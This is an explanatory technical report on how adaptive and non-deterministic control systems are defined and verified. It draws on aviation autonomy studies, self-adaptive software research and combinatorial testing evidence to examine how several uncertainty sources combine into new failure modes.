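# Adaptive and non-deterministic systems: how uncertainties combine to produce new failures

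## What adaptive and non-deterministic systems are

An adaptive system changes how it turns inputs into actions based on what it experiences while running, as when a flight controller retunes itself after wing damage. A non-deterministic system can produce different outputs from the same input and observable state, as when a chatbot answers the same question in different words each time. Both properties can make a machine more capable, but they also make it harder to show that the machine is safe by the usual method of giving it an input and checking for the expected output.

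*Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (US National Research Council, 2014) lists eight high-priority research projects. NASA's aeronautics directorate requested the study (Nanowerk, 2014), which was carried out by a committee of aviation and control specialists. The committee used its own judgement to select four of the projects as the most urgent and most difficult, and did not rank those four. One of them is to find methods to "characterize and bound the behavior of adaptive/nondeterministic systems over their complete life cycle".

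Their reasons concern the tools that designers and testers already have. An aircraft meets many random inputs at once, such as wind gusts and sensor readings with unknown biases that drift over time. Designers often describe these inputs with linearised models and normal distributions. A linearised model replaces a curved relation between cause and effect with a straight line that fits near one operating point. This is convenient because the combined effect of two disturbances is then the sum of their separate effects. A normal distribution is a bell curve, on which very large deviations almost never occur. The committee thought that these simplifications often miss the complexities of advanced autonomous systems, and that the common design tools cannot easily handle more complex descriptions.

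Testers also have too many cases to cover. They run large sets of scripts and check each output, but the number of possible behaviours and configurations grows exponentially. Twenty inputs with ten settings each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need about three million years. The committee did not expect faster processors or cloud computing to let testers keep up with this growth.

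It therefore set researchers four tasks. The first is to develop mathematical models of adaptive, non-deterministic and learning processes in humans and machines. The second is to develop performance criteria, such as stability (small disturbances lead to small departures), robustness (requirements hold for every deviation within a stated set) and resilience (the system recovers from a deviation outside that set). These criteria should cover both basic flight performance and air traffic management. The third is to find ways of characterising behaviour that go beyond input-output testing. The fourth is to work out what humans now do to keep such systems within limits, and how machines could take over that work.

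### A feedback loop with a memory

In a simple control system, a thermostat reads the temperature of a room every five minutes and then sets the power of an air conditioner that can heat as well as cool. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the plant, the engineering term for the thing being controlled. Together they form a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the power the controller sets changes the temperature it reads next. Aircraft work in the same way. The National Research Council committee described the cycle as observe, orient, decide and act, and gave the example of a digital flight control system that repeats it 30 times a second.

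The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the inputs still to come, settles what happens next. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe it informally as a snapshot of a system's time-varying properties. In this simple room the state is one number, the error *e*, which is the wanted temperature minus the measured one. The controller sets a power of *K* × *e* kilowatts. The number *K* is the gain: it measures how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. If each kilowatt moves the room by *b* degrees in five minutes, and if one ignores heat that leaks through the walls, then

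next error = (1 − *bK*) × present error.

Let *b* be 0.5. With a gain of 1, the error halves at every step, so a room that starts four degrees too cold is off by two degrees, then one, then half a degree. With a gain of 5, the multiplier is −1.5, so the same room becomes six degrees too hot, then nine degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing until the unit runs at full power.

Suppose the owner requires the room to come within one degree of the target in half an hour or less. The system can miss that requirement in at least two ways, because the room can warm too slowly or its temperature can swing. Each is a failure mode, a distinct way a system stops meeting its requirements.

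A learning thermostat estimates *b* each night from the day's readings and sets its gain to 0.5 ÷ *b*, which brings the product *bK* back to 0.5. If someone puts a screen in front of the unit and *b* drops to a third of its old value, a thermostat with its gain fixed at 1 would need forty minutes to bring a four-degree error below one degree, which is too slow to meet the requirement. The learning thermostat raises its gain to 3 overnight and meets the requirement again the next day. Unlike the fixed thermostat, however, it now stores a gain that reflects the screen, and that gain stays at 3 until the following night even if someone removes the screen at breakfast.

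### The two definitions

The National Academies report defines both terms in its summary. Adaptive systems "have the ability to modify their behavior in response to their external environment". They learn from operational or simulated experience, so their response to a given set of inputs varies and presumably improves over time. Non-deterministic systems "may or may not be adaptive". They don't always respond in the same way to identical inputs, because of chance influences from a complex internal architecture or from their surroundings.

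The opening sentence on adaptive systems is too broad on its own. It also covers a thermostat with a fixed gain, which changes its behaviour in response to its environment by heating more when the room is colder. The sentence about learning adds the necessary requirement that the response to the *same* inputs vary with experience. Let *y* be what the system measures, *u* what it does, and *θ* the numbers in its rule, such as the gain. Any controller computes *u* = *f*(*y*, *θ*). It is adaptive if it also updates *θ* while it runs, by a second rule *θ*(next) = *g*(*θ*, *y*, *u*). It is non-deterministic if *u* also depends on a quantity *w* that the observer cannot see, so that *u* = *f*(*y*, *θ*, *w*).

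The line between *θ* and the rest of the state is a convention. Mathematically, one can always treat the gain as one more state variable and the whole system as a fixed, more complicated rule. This is why Wilkinson and colleagues note that a controller becomes non-linear once it adjusts its own parameters. The distinction is still useful because *θ* usually changes slowly and still reflects past conditions after they no longer hold.

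Nothing in the two definitions makes one property bring the other along. All four combinations exist:

| | Deterministic | Non-deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| **Not adaptive** | Thermostat with one fixed gain | Collision-avoidance program that picks left or right at random |
| **Adaptive** | Thermostat that recomputes its gain each night by a fixed formula | Controller that tries random actions and keeps those that work |

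The National Research Council also treated the properties as separate in its comparison of advanced automation with advanced autonomy. It listed learning from feedback, different responses to identical inputs, and emergent behaviour (behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows alone) individually, and rated all three as "sometimes" present in advanced automation and "usually" present in advanced autonomy.

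The terms are joined in "adaptive/nondeterministic" because both properties break the same assumption. Traditional verification and certification, the National Research Council explains, assume that a given input produces a predictable output, apart from some measurement error. The two properties break this assumption in different ways. The learning thermostat gives the same result every time if a tester resets it to its factory settings and replays the same week. The random collision-avoidance program gives varying results, but their probabilities stay the same from run to run, so a tester can get a meaningful average from many runs. A controller that both learns and acts at random can learn something different on each run, so the probabilities on the hundredth run may differ from those on the first.

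### Four things that go by the name of non-determinism

The simplest kind of non-determinism is random choice with known probabilities. *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)* (Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues, 2007) describes two aircraft approaching head-on at the same height, where each pilot turns left or right with equal probability. Half the time, both pilots turn to their own right or both to their own left, and the aircraft pass each other. Otherwise, one pilot turns left and the other right, which takes both aircraft toward the same side and keeps them on a collision course. Because the probabilities are known, an engineer can calculate how often the system fails. US flight rules remove the one-in-two risk by requiring both pilots to turn right.

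A specification can also leave a choice open without assigning probabilities to the options. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, gives an example from the programming language C. The call `foo(a=1, a=2)` assigns two values to one variable, and the language standard does not specify which assignment comes last. The variable may hold 1 or 2 afterwards, depending on the compiler. A programmer who tests with only one compiler may get the same result in every test and learn nothing about the other. Edwards' compiler could warn him about the mistake when both assignments appeared in the call itself, but it gave no warning once he moved them into separate functions.

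Edwards's general criterion is that a model is deterministic if the outputs it includes are a function *d*(*s*, *i*) of only the specification *s* and the inputs *i* that it includes. The implementer's choices *c* and everything else in the environment *e* may affect other things, such as running time or power consumption, but not those outputs. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on which outputs the model includes. A program that always prints the right number, sometimes after one millisecond and sometimes after fifty, is deterministic for an accountant who needs only the number, but it may not be for someone who uses it to steer an aircraft, where timing also matters.

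Sirjani, in *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism*, goes further and proposes describing every relevant uncertainty as open choice over time, including chance, timing and the behaviour of people and AI components. In this approach, a probability is a refinement of an open choice, and design means narrowing the permitted choices step by step. The approach suits proofs that something bad never happens, since such a proof has to cover every permitted choice. It suits questions of frequency less well, because an engineer who has to show that a failure is rarer than one in a million flights needs probabilities, which a set of possibilities leaves out. Sirjani conjectures, but does not prove, that such models suffice for every specified system.

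Variation can also come from hidden state, even when no one has made a random choice or left anything open on purpose. Suppose two threads, which are strands of one program that run side by side, each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. The counter ends at 7 if one thread finishes before the other begins, but at 6 if both read the 5 before either writes its result. The input is the same in both cases, and only the timing, which the user never sees, differs. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) warn in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* that programs whose parts interact without constraints on order may show unintended behaviour and resist rigorous testing. Wilkinson and colleagues point out, however, that the exact moment of a calculation inside a flight computer can vary a great deal without harm, as long as the whole computation finishes before its deadline.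 Some language models also vary their answers at "temperature zero", the setting meant to switch off random sampling, so removing deliberate randomness need not remove the variation.

Unlike the others, a chaotic system is deterministic, but it is hard to predict because its starting state is not known exactly. A standard example is the rule *x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*), for a number *x* between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows *x* exactly can compute every later value. But a small gap between two starting values doubles on average at each step, so a gap of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about twenty steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

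In practice the categories overlap. Most "random" numbers in computers come from a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed. A programmer who knows the seed can replay every choice, but for everyone else the seed is hidden state.

### Ideal and functional determinism

Whether a system counts as deterministic seems to depend partly on who is observing it. In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) concludes that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that we cannot decide whether a model is deterministic until we have specified its inputs, what counts as its behaviour, and who observes it.

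Neidhoefer and colleagues drew a practical distinction for aviation between two kinds of determinism. A system has *ideal* determinism if exactly repeatable inputs and initial conditions give exactly repeatable outputs. It has *functional* determinism if the outputs repeat whenever the inputs and initial conditions repeat within the limits of what an observer can measure. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that turns right if an obstacle lies at a relative heading of zero degrees or more, and left otherwise. It turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°. An observer who can measure headings only to about one degree sees opposite reactions to what looks like the same encounter. For this observer, the program is functionally non-deterministic even though it is ideally deterministic.

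They also ran a simulation in which five identical vehicles started from symmetric positions, and four of them had to reach a goal on the far side of a common meeting point. The vehicles were steered by a popular method called the potential field, in which a vehicle is attracted to its goal and repelled by other vehicles. The researchers ran the simulation four times, adding a little noise to the starting positions each time. A pilot or air traffic controller could not have told the four starts apart, and the early motion looked alike, but the paths differed drastically once the vehicles closed in on each other. With a second guidance method, the paths stayed nearly the same despite significant noise, and the vehicles passed each other on the right, as human pilots do. Four runs in such a symmetric arrangement show that paths can diverge this way, but not how often they would in ordinary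 traffic.

Functional determinism can be defined with two thresholds. For an observer who cannot distinguish inputs closer together than δ and accepts output differences smaller than ε, a system is functionally deterministic if inputs within δ of each other always produce outputs within ε. Neidhoefer and colleagues concede that "small" and "large" are subjective until someone sets such thresholds, and they expected regulators to need quantitative measures. A rule of always turning right removes the ambiguity for obstacles directly ahead, but an aircraft should not turn right into an obstacle far to its right. The system must therefore still switch between left and right at some obstacle position, and the designer can only move that switch to a position where encounters are rarer or less dangerous.

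### Three hard cases

Many autopilots use gain scheduling, in which the autopilot reads the airspeed and looks up the gain for that speed in a table. Wilkinson and colleagues classify gain scheduling as non-adaptive, even though the autopilot may behave very differently at low and high speeds, because engineers worked out every entry in the table in advance. An adaptive controller compares its actual performance with a goal and refines its parameters accordingly. Gain scheduling is also non-adaptive under the definition used here, because the table yields the same command for a given airspeed and error on the thousandth flight as on the first.

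A neural network that is fixed after training is a less clear-cut case. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge that the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates built with one. A detailed model of the fuel system supplied pairs of sensor readings and true fuel levels, the training procedure adjusted the weights until the network's error was small enough, and the engineers then fixed the weights permanently. Although the network learned during development, it is a fixed function in flight and therefore not adaptive. Wilkinson and colleagues regard the concerns about its use as much the same as for a conventional design, provided that someone has thoroughly reviewed its non-linear behaviour.

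They also use the term more loosely, calling a system adaptive even if it adapted only during design. The difference matters when a manufacturer collects data in service, retrains the network and installs the new version every few months. The system doesn't adapt between updates, but the product as a whole adapts over several years, with the manufacturer's staff as part of the feedback loop. The Research Council's phrase "complete life cycle" covers that slower process too.

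The third case is a deterministic learner that looks random. Suppose a tester compares two of the learning thermostats, one fresh from the factory with a gain of 1 and one that spent yesterday behind a screen and now has a gain of 3. When both sense a room that is one degree too cold, the first sets one kilowatt and the second sets three. A tester who doesn't know their histories sees identical devices give different outputs for identical inputs, and may well log the result as random. The cybernetician Ashby (1947) made the general point that when the observed variables do not determine what a system does next, the system either appears chaotic to the experimenter or forces him to refer to its past history. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say that predicting an adaptive system's performance requires knowing what it has learned from.

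So the thermostat is adaptive, ideally deterministic, and functionally non-deterministic for that tester. Displaying the current gain would make the thermostat predictable to the tester. A system with millions of adjustable numbers is harder to make predictable. With a complete record, the tester could replay what happened, but reading the record would hardly help anyone predict what the system will do next.

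### The claim to examine

In this report, an uncertainty source is anything that makes a system's behaviour differ from what the designer's model predicts, such as sensor noise, a wrong parameter or an unclear goal.

1. Real systems face many uncertainty sources at once.
2. The sources are not independent: one can change the size or the effect of another.
3. An adaptive system in a feedback loop reacts to the sources, and its reactions change what it meets next.
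4. Therefore testers who vary one source at a time can miss failures.

The thermostat shows that the conclusion can be true. In the normal room, *b* is 0.5. One uncertainty is that the gain may still be 3 the morning after somebody removes the screen. Another is that somebody may close the door to the next room, so the same heat warms half as much air and *b* doubles to 1.

| Situation | *b* | *K* | Multiplier 1 − *bK* | What the error does |
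|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
| Old gain only | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Overshoots, but halves in size |
| Closed door only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Vanishes in one step |
| Both | 1 | 3 | −2 | Changes sign and doubles |

A tester who tried the two changes separately would pass the thermostat both times, and the closed door would seem to improve it. Together, the changes turn an error of one degree into two, then four, then eight, until the unit reaches full power. They don't need a common cause. The harm comes from multiplying *b* by *K* inside the loop. This qualifies the second premise, because sources can be statistically independent of each other and still combine in their effects. The third premise matters because the dangerous gain was the thermostat's correct response to yesterday's screen.

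The argument does not apply to a linear loop with fixed, known parameters in which every uncertainty enters as an added disturbance. In such a loop, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Two disturbances might still together exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone, but an engineer could work that out from the separate tests. The argument also shows only that uncertainties can combine harmfully. How often they do so in real systems is an empirical question.

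## Sources of uncertainty and how they interact

The thermostat failed because two individually harmless changes, a gain left over from the day before and a closed door, acted on it at the same time. To find such pairs in a larger system, an engineer needs to know where uncertainties come from, what kind each one is, and how to measure the part of their joint effect that separate tests miss.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

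*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance variation inherent in a phenomenon, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from our imperfect knowledge of it (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*).

A cheap thermometer can have both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Its readings might scatter at random by about 0.4 degrees, which is aleatory, while an unnoticed calibration error makes every reading half a degree too high, which is epistemic. Averaging 100 readings cuts the error from the scatter to about 0.04 degrees, because this error falls with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging doesn't reduce the calibration error, but one comparison with a good thermometer would reveal it.

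The two kinds of uncertainty also build up differently. If a robot's estimate of its position picks up a random error of about one centimetre at each of 100 steps, the errors partly cancel and typically total about ten centimetres. If the error is one centimetre in the same direction every time, the total is a metre. A designer who treated this unknown constant as random noise would underestimate the total error tenfold.

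The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. A gust is chance variation for an autopilot that detects wind only when it hits the wing, but an aircraft with a forward-looking wind sensor could predict part of the gust.

Epistemic uncertainty can concern a number in the model or the form of the model itself. Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues call these parametric and structural uncertainty in *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*. In the thermostat, not knowing how much a kilowatt changes the temperature is parametric, while leaving out the heat that leaks through the walls is structural. Weyns and colleagues report that research on self-adaptive systems has dealt mainly with parametric uncertainty and very little with structural uncertainty. This gap is serious because more data may not reveal that an equation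 lacks a term, even though it will improve the estimate of a parameter.

### Where uncertainty enters

Much of the work on combined uncertainties comes from software engineers who study self-adaptive systems. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) describes such a system as having two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, and the managing system changes the managed system's configuration by repeating four steps. It monitors the managed system and its surroundings, analyses whether a change is necessary, plans the change, and executes it. Engineers call this the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and the knowledge they share. In the notation used earlier, the managed system computes *u* = *f*(*y*, *θ*), where *θ* is its configuration, and the managing system supplies the rule *g* that updates *θ*.

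*The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Troya and colleagues, 2022) uses a news website called Znn.com as its main example. The site's load balancer spreads readers' requests over several servers, with more servers in reserve. When traffic surges, the managing system can start another server, block suspicious visitors, make visitors solve a puzzle that is hard for bots, or send lower-quality pages.

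Cámara and colleagues sort the uncertainties of such a system by location, using six classes from an earlier review of 51 studies. The news site has examples of all six:

| Location | Example from the news site |
|---|---|
| Model | The managing system stores response times only in coarse steps |
| Adaptation functions | The sensor that measures response time is imprecise |
| Goals | Nobody has specified when security matters more than cost |
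| Environment | A surge of requests may come from readers or from an attacker |
| Resources | A reserve server may be unavailable when the site needs it |
| Managed system | The database may slow down once it holds more records than its designers intended |

Sensors appear under adaptation functions because measuring is one of the managing system's functions. The location of an uncertainty doesn't determine whether it is aleatory or epistemic. In the environment, for example, the exact arrival time of each request is a matter of chance (aleatory), while the identity of the visitors behind a surge is a fact unavailable to the site (epistemic).

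### Defining interaction and new failure modes

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be some measured result, such as a response time, when one uncertainty has size *a* and another has size *b*. (In this formula *f* and *b* do not have the meanings they had for the thermostat.) A size of 0 means that the quantity has exactly the value the designer assumed. The first uncertainty alone changes the result by *f*(*a*, 0) − *f*(0, 0), and the second alone changes it by *f*(0, *b*) − *f*(0, 0). The interaction *I* is what remains of the joint change after one subtracts both separate changes:

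*I* = *f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, 0) − *f*(0, *b*) + *f*(0, 0).

For the thermostat, the result is the size of the error five minutes after the room was one degree off. It is 0.5 degrees in the normal room, 0.5 with the old gain, 0 with the closed door, and 2 with both. The interaction is 2 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 2 degrees. An engineer who added the two separate effects would predict no remaining error.

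*I* can also be negative, when two uncertainties partly offset each other. Cámara and colleagues note that this happens often in the physical world, although most analysis methods assume the worst case. *I* also depends on the choice of *f*. If two faults each double a response time of 100 milliseconds (ms), together they make it 400 ms, and the interaction is 400 − 200 − 200 + 100 = 100 ms. On a logarithmic scale, where doublings add, the interaction is zero. The safest choice of *f* is therefore the quantity in the requirement.

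A failure mode is *new* here if it occurs under *a* and *b* together but not under either one alone or when both are absent. A new failure mode can occur even when *I* is zero in the underlying measurement. For example, if a site responds in 800 ms, each of two faults adds 100 ms, and the limit is 950 ms, the effects add exactly, so *I* is zero, but the two faults together break the limit. A large interaction does no harm if the result stays well inside its limit.

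The definition also needs a range for each uncertainty. In the normal room, a gain of 5 makes the temperature swing more and more widely even with no door closed. Growing swings are therefore a new failure mode only if the gain cannot go that high, for instance because the designer has capped it at 3.

A failure mode is new in this sense if it appears only when uncertainties combine, whether or not anyone has listed it. The growing swings would still count after an engineer had written them down, and only a test of combined conditions would catch them. Suppose instead that the air conditioner blows a fuse whenever it runs at full power, and the hazard analysis doesn't mention it. That failure is just an omission from the analysis, because a tester would find it by running the unit at full power, without any second uncertainty.

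### A server that nobody needed

The "Uncertainty Interaction Problem", as Cámara and colleagues call it, is the difficulty of representing different uncertainties together and working out their joint effect. They argue that existing methods mostly handle each uncertainty in isolation, although uncertainties are rarely independent. Their simplest example is deciding whether the news site is too slow.

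The following numbers are illustrative. The site should start another server if its response time reaches 950 ms, and its model rounds every response time to the nearest 200 ms. The true response time is 880 ms, so the site needs no extra server. The sensor reads 40 ms too high.

| Situation | Value the site compares with 950 ms | Starts a server? |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement error, no rounding | 880 | No |
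| Rounding only | 800 | No |
| Measurement error only | 920 | No |
| Both | 1,000 | Yes |

Rounding alone lowers the value by 80 ms and measurement error alone raises it by 40 ms, so from the separate tests we would expect a joint value of 840 ms. The actual value is 1,000 ms, so the interaction adds 160 ms, and the site pays for a server it doesn't need.

The failure happens because rounding in effect moves the limit. Every value from 900 to 1,100 ms becomes 1,000 ms, so the site starts a server at 900 ms instead of 950. If the limit is below 900 ms, the site can make the opposite mistake and fail to start a server it needs. With a limit of 850 ms, a true value of 910 ms and a reading of 880 ms, the site should start a server. It would do so with either the measurement error or the rounding alone, but with both, the reading of 880 rounds down to 800 and no server starts. Setting the limit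 at exactly 900 ms would remove the effect of rounding, because rounding never carries a value across 900. But both mistakes would still be possible, because measurement error alone can turn 880 into 920 or 910 into 880.

For such cases, Cámara and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to the comparison with the limit and multiplying it by the degree of uncertainty from rounding, on the grounds that the two sources are independent. This is doubtful, because the site rounds the *measured* value, so for a given true value the measurement error completely determines the rounding error. The rounding error is −80 ms for a reading of 880 ms and +80 ms for a reading of 920 ms.

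The dependence can matter a good deal. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution around the true 880 ms with a standard deviation of 40 ms. About 4% exceed 950 ms, but about 31% exceed 900 ms and therefore start a needless server. A fixed factor for rounding cannot account for this, because the effect of rounding changes with the reading. The engineer can instead calculate how often the reading exceeds 900 ms. Independence would be a better approximation if the readings were spread over several 200 ms steps, because the rounding error would then depend little on the measurement error.

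### Choosing between uncertain options

The site must also choose a remedy. It gives each one a utility, a score that combines performance and cost using weights for their importance. Its model may include, for example, an estimate that starting a server cuts the response time by 500 ms and costs five dollars an hour. The weights are uncertain, and so are both of these figures, because an extra server doesn't always help by the same amount.

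Cámara and colleagues compare two strategies with utilities of 0.7 ± 0.3 and 0.65 ± 0.2 (mean ± standard deviation). They put the probability that the first has the higher utility at 0.15 and recommend the second. But if the utilities are independent and normally distributed, their difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, so the probability is about 0.55.

The figure of 0.15 probably comes from a different comparison rule. Bertoa, Moreno and colleagues, in *Expressing Measurement Uncertainty in OCL/UML Datatypes*, divide a comparison into "less", "equal" and "greater", and count the overlap between the two bell curves as the probability that the values are equal. For these two utilities, the areas work out at about 0.05 for "less", 0.80 for "equal" and 0.15 for "greater". (The same calculation does not reproduce the examples that Bertoa and colleagues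 print, so the explanation is likely but not certain.)

The overlap measures how hard it is to tell the two curves apart, not the chance that two draws from them are equal, which is zero for continuous quantities. Even under this rule, the first strategy is more likely to come out above the second than below it. Someone who dislikes risk may still prefer the second strategy for its smaller spread, but the 0.15 does not show that it will usually do better.

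### Late detection and slow start-up

Sensing errors can combine with uncertainty about how long a remedy takes. Cámara and colleagues note that a new server may take from a few seconds to several minutes to start. If the sensor reads too low, the site notices the problem late and then also has to wait for the server. They measure the harm by the gap in utility that accumulates over time, and argue that the gap caused by both uncertainties together differs from the sum of the gaps caused by each alone.

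The two delays add up, so any interaction must come from what happens during the wait. Suppose requests begin to exceed the site's capacity, and the excess grows by one request per second every second. After *t* seconds, the excess is *t* requests per second and the backlog is *t*²/2 requests. In the planned case, the site detects the excess at once and the server starts in 60 seconds.

| Situation | Total wait | Backlog |
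|---|---|---|
| As planned | 60 s | 1,800 |
| Detection 30 s late | 90 s | 4,050 |
| Start-up 60 s slower | 120 s | 7,200 |
| Both | 150 s | 11,250 |

The interaction is 1,800 requests. If the site can hold 10,000 waiting requests, it can handle either delay alone but not both together. If the excess stayed constant instead of growing, the backlog would rise in a straight line and the interaction would be zero.

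### When one uncertainty removes a warning

Cámara and colleagues also describe a robot that has to reach a target on a limited battery. In one scenario, a person and an obstacle stand in a corridor. If the robot's map shows the obstacle as a crude box, the robot bumps into a protruding part but still arrives. If the map omits the person, the robot finds its way blocked, turns back and arrives by the other side. With both errors, it turns back, hits the obstacle and runs out of power, which neither error could cause alone. The energy used by the detour and the collision may simply add up here, like the two faults of 100 ms each.

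In another scenario, one of two corridors is dark. If the map doesn't record this, a robot with a camera still notices the darkness at the entrance, because its camera works poorly there. It recharges and takes the other corridor. A robot whose map does record the darkness, but which has a flat-scanning laser instead of a camera, takes the lit corridor. It collides with obstacles outside the plane of the laser, but recharges on the way and arrives. A robot with both the laser and the wrong map enters the dark corridor, because the laser works equally well in the dark and so doesn't expose the map's error as the camera's weakness did. An obstacle then blocks its way, and the battery dies before it gets back to the charging station.

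By the definition above, however, this is not clearly a new failure mode. Cámara and colleagues observe that the robot with the laser and the correct map would have failed in much the same way if its planner had chosen the dark corridor. The laser alone could therefore cause the failure, and the wrong map only made the robot more likely to take that corridor.

These examples are constructed, so they show how interactions can arise but not how often. Few researchers seem to have made interaction their main subject. When 29 participants described their interests before a 2023 seminar on uncertainty in self-adaptive systems, Weyns and colleagues counted 15 mentions of mitigating uncertainty but only 3 of its propagation and interaction.

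### Products and shared causes

When an outcome depends on the product of two uncertain quantities, each can look irrelevant when studied alone. The two pilots from the previous section, who turn left or right at random, are an example. If a right turn counts as +1 and a left turn as −1, the aircraft pass each other when the product of the two numbers is +1 and stay on a collision course when it is −1. Knowing only one pilot's choice doesn't change the odds, because the other pilot is still equally likely to turn either way.

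Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, put a number on this. They divide the variance of a result, which measures its spread, among the inputs and their combinations. For a result *Y* with independent inputs *X*₁ and *X*₂, the first-order index of *X*₁ is

*S*₁ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*₁]) ÷ Var(*Y*).

Here E[*Y* | *X*₁] is the average of *Y* for a given value of *X*₁. The index is the share of the variance that comes from *X*₁ alone. The interaction share is 1 − *S*₁ − *S*₂. If *Y* = *X*₁*X*₂ and both inputs average zero, then E[*Y* | *X*₁] = *X*₁ × 0 = 0 for every value of *X*₁. Both first-order indices are then zero, so all of the variance comes from the interaction.

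Most quantities in engineering don't average zero. If both inputs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, interaction makes up only about 0.5% of the variance of their product. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share rises to about 11%. This is why engineers can often add up the effects of small errors, even in a control loop where errors in the gain and in the plant multiply. A small interaction share doesn't rule out a rare failure, though, because variance measures the overall spread and is a poor guide to the extremes.

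When two sources of uncertainty share a cause, they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one flight in a million. But suppose a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. That cause alone disables both computers on one flight in 10,000. Independent double failures add less than one in a million, so the pair fails about a hundred times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would expect.

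Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. It makes the loss of both computers far more frequent, but it isn't a new failure mode, because that loss was always possible. Cutting the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce double failures about ninefold, whereas adding a third computer with the same power supply would hardly help.

### How many conditions real failures need

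Records of real failures give some idea of how common such combinations are. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions must hold at once for software to fail. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two. A failure that requires two or more conditions fits the definition of a new failure mode, since no single condition triggers it.

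One study analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was developing, and compared them with earlier studies. One of the earlier studies covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Only 109 of the 342 software-related recalls had enough detail to count the conditions that had to combine to cause the failure. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives a two-condition example, in which a device failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

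In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. The Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help, is the closest of these examples to an autonomous system, and testing all pairs of inputs missed the largest share of bugs there. It found over 80% of two classes of bugs in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

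Later work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, supports the general pattern. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures "in thousands of failure reports" involved no more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, adds that most failures came from one or two factors, and progressively fewer from three or more.

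These findings make testing far more manageable than trying every combination. In the earlier example of 20 inputs with ten settings each, every test covers 190 pairs of settings. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs in 180 tests, and estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four settings.

The evidence that uncertainties combine to produce new failures is mixed. Changing one condition at a time misses real failures, but a great many failures seem to need no combination at all. Kuhn and colleagues note that even some famous disasters had a single trigger. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of its predecessor, for which engineers had written the software. When failures do need a combination, it is usually a small one, and few of the recorded cases involve many uncertainties at once.

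However, the records may undercount failures that require larger combinations of conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to diagnose, so it is less likely to be recorded with its causes identified. More than two-thirds of the medical recalls lacked the necessary detail, and nobody knows whether those failures were equally simple. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the finished products they examined were easier to trigger than those in software under development, which counts against the idea that only obscure combinations survive testing. They still called for many more studies of other kinds of software.

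The count may mislead for adaptive systems. Kuhn and colleagues caution that testing combinations may work less well where behaviour depends on sequences of events, and an adaptive system stores such sequences in its parameters. The thermostat's failure needs only two conditions, an old gain and a closed door, but the gain reached 3 only because of a screen, a day of readings and an overnight update. A tester who varied the room and the weather on a freshly reset thermostat could cover every pair of inputs without seeing the failure.

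Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found something similar in ordinary software. They concluded that "Mandelbugs", faults that are hard to locate because of their complexity, tend to need more interacting factors than other bugs. Some of these factors are indirect, and testing combinations gives high assurance of finding such bugs only if the indirect factors are present during the test. Testing an adaptive system this way would mean treating its learned parameters as inputs too.

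### Robots with several faults at once

*Who Is Responsible?* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) examines how a robot's managing system copes when several things go wrong together. It points out that most self-adaptive robots have one fixed remedy for each symptom, which fails when a symptom has several possible causes or a fault produces several symptoms. If a drone's camera stops, for example, the components that combine and interpret its images also stop producing useful output, and restarting those components won't help.

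Their managing system therefore lists several remedies for each symptom. It can choose between them using three kinds of information: which components depend on which others, how serious each symptom is, and how long each remedy takes. They tested it on a set of programs that combine colour and depth images and label the objects in them. In each run, they introduced three faults at once, one from each of three levels of seriousness. They did 162 runs for each of the eight ways of switching the three kinds of information on or off.

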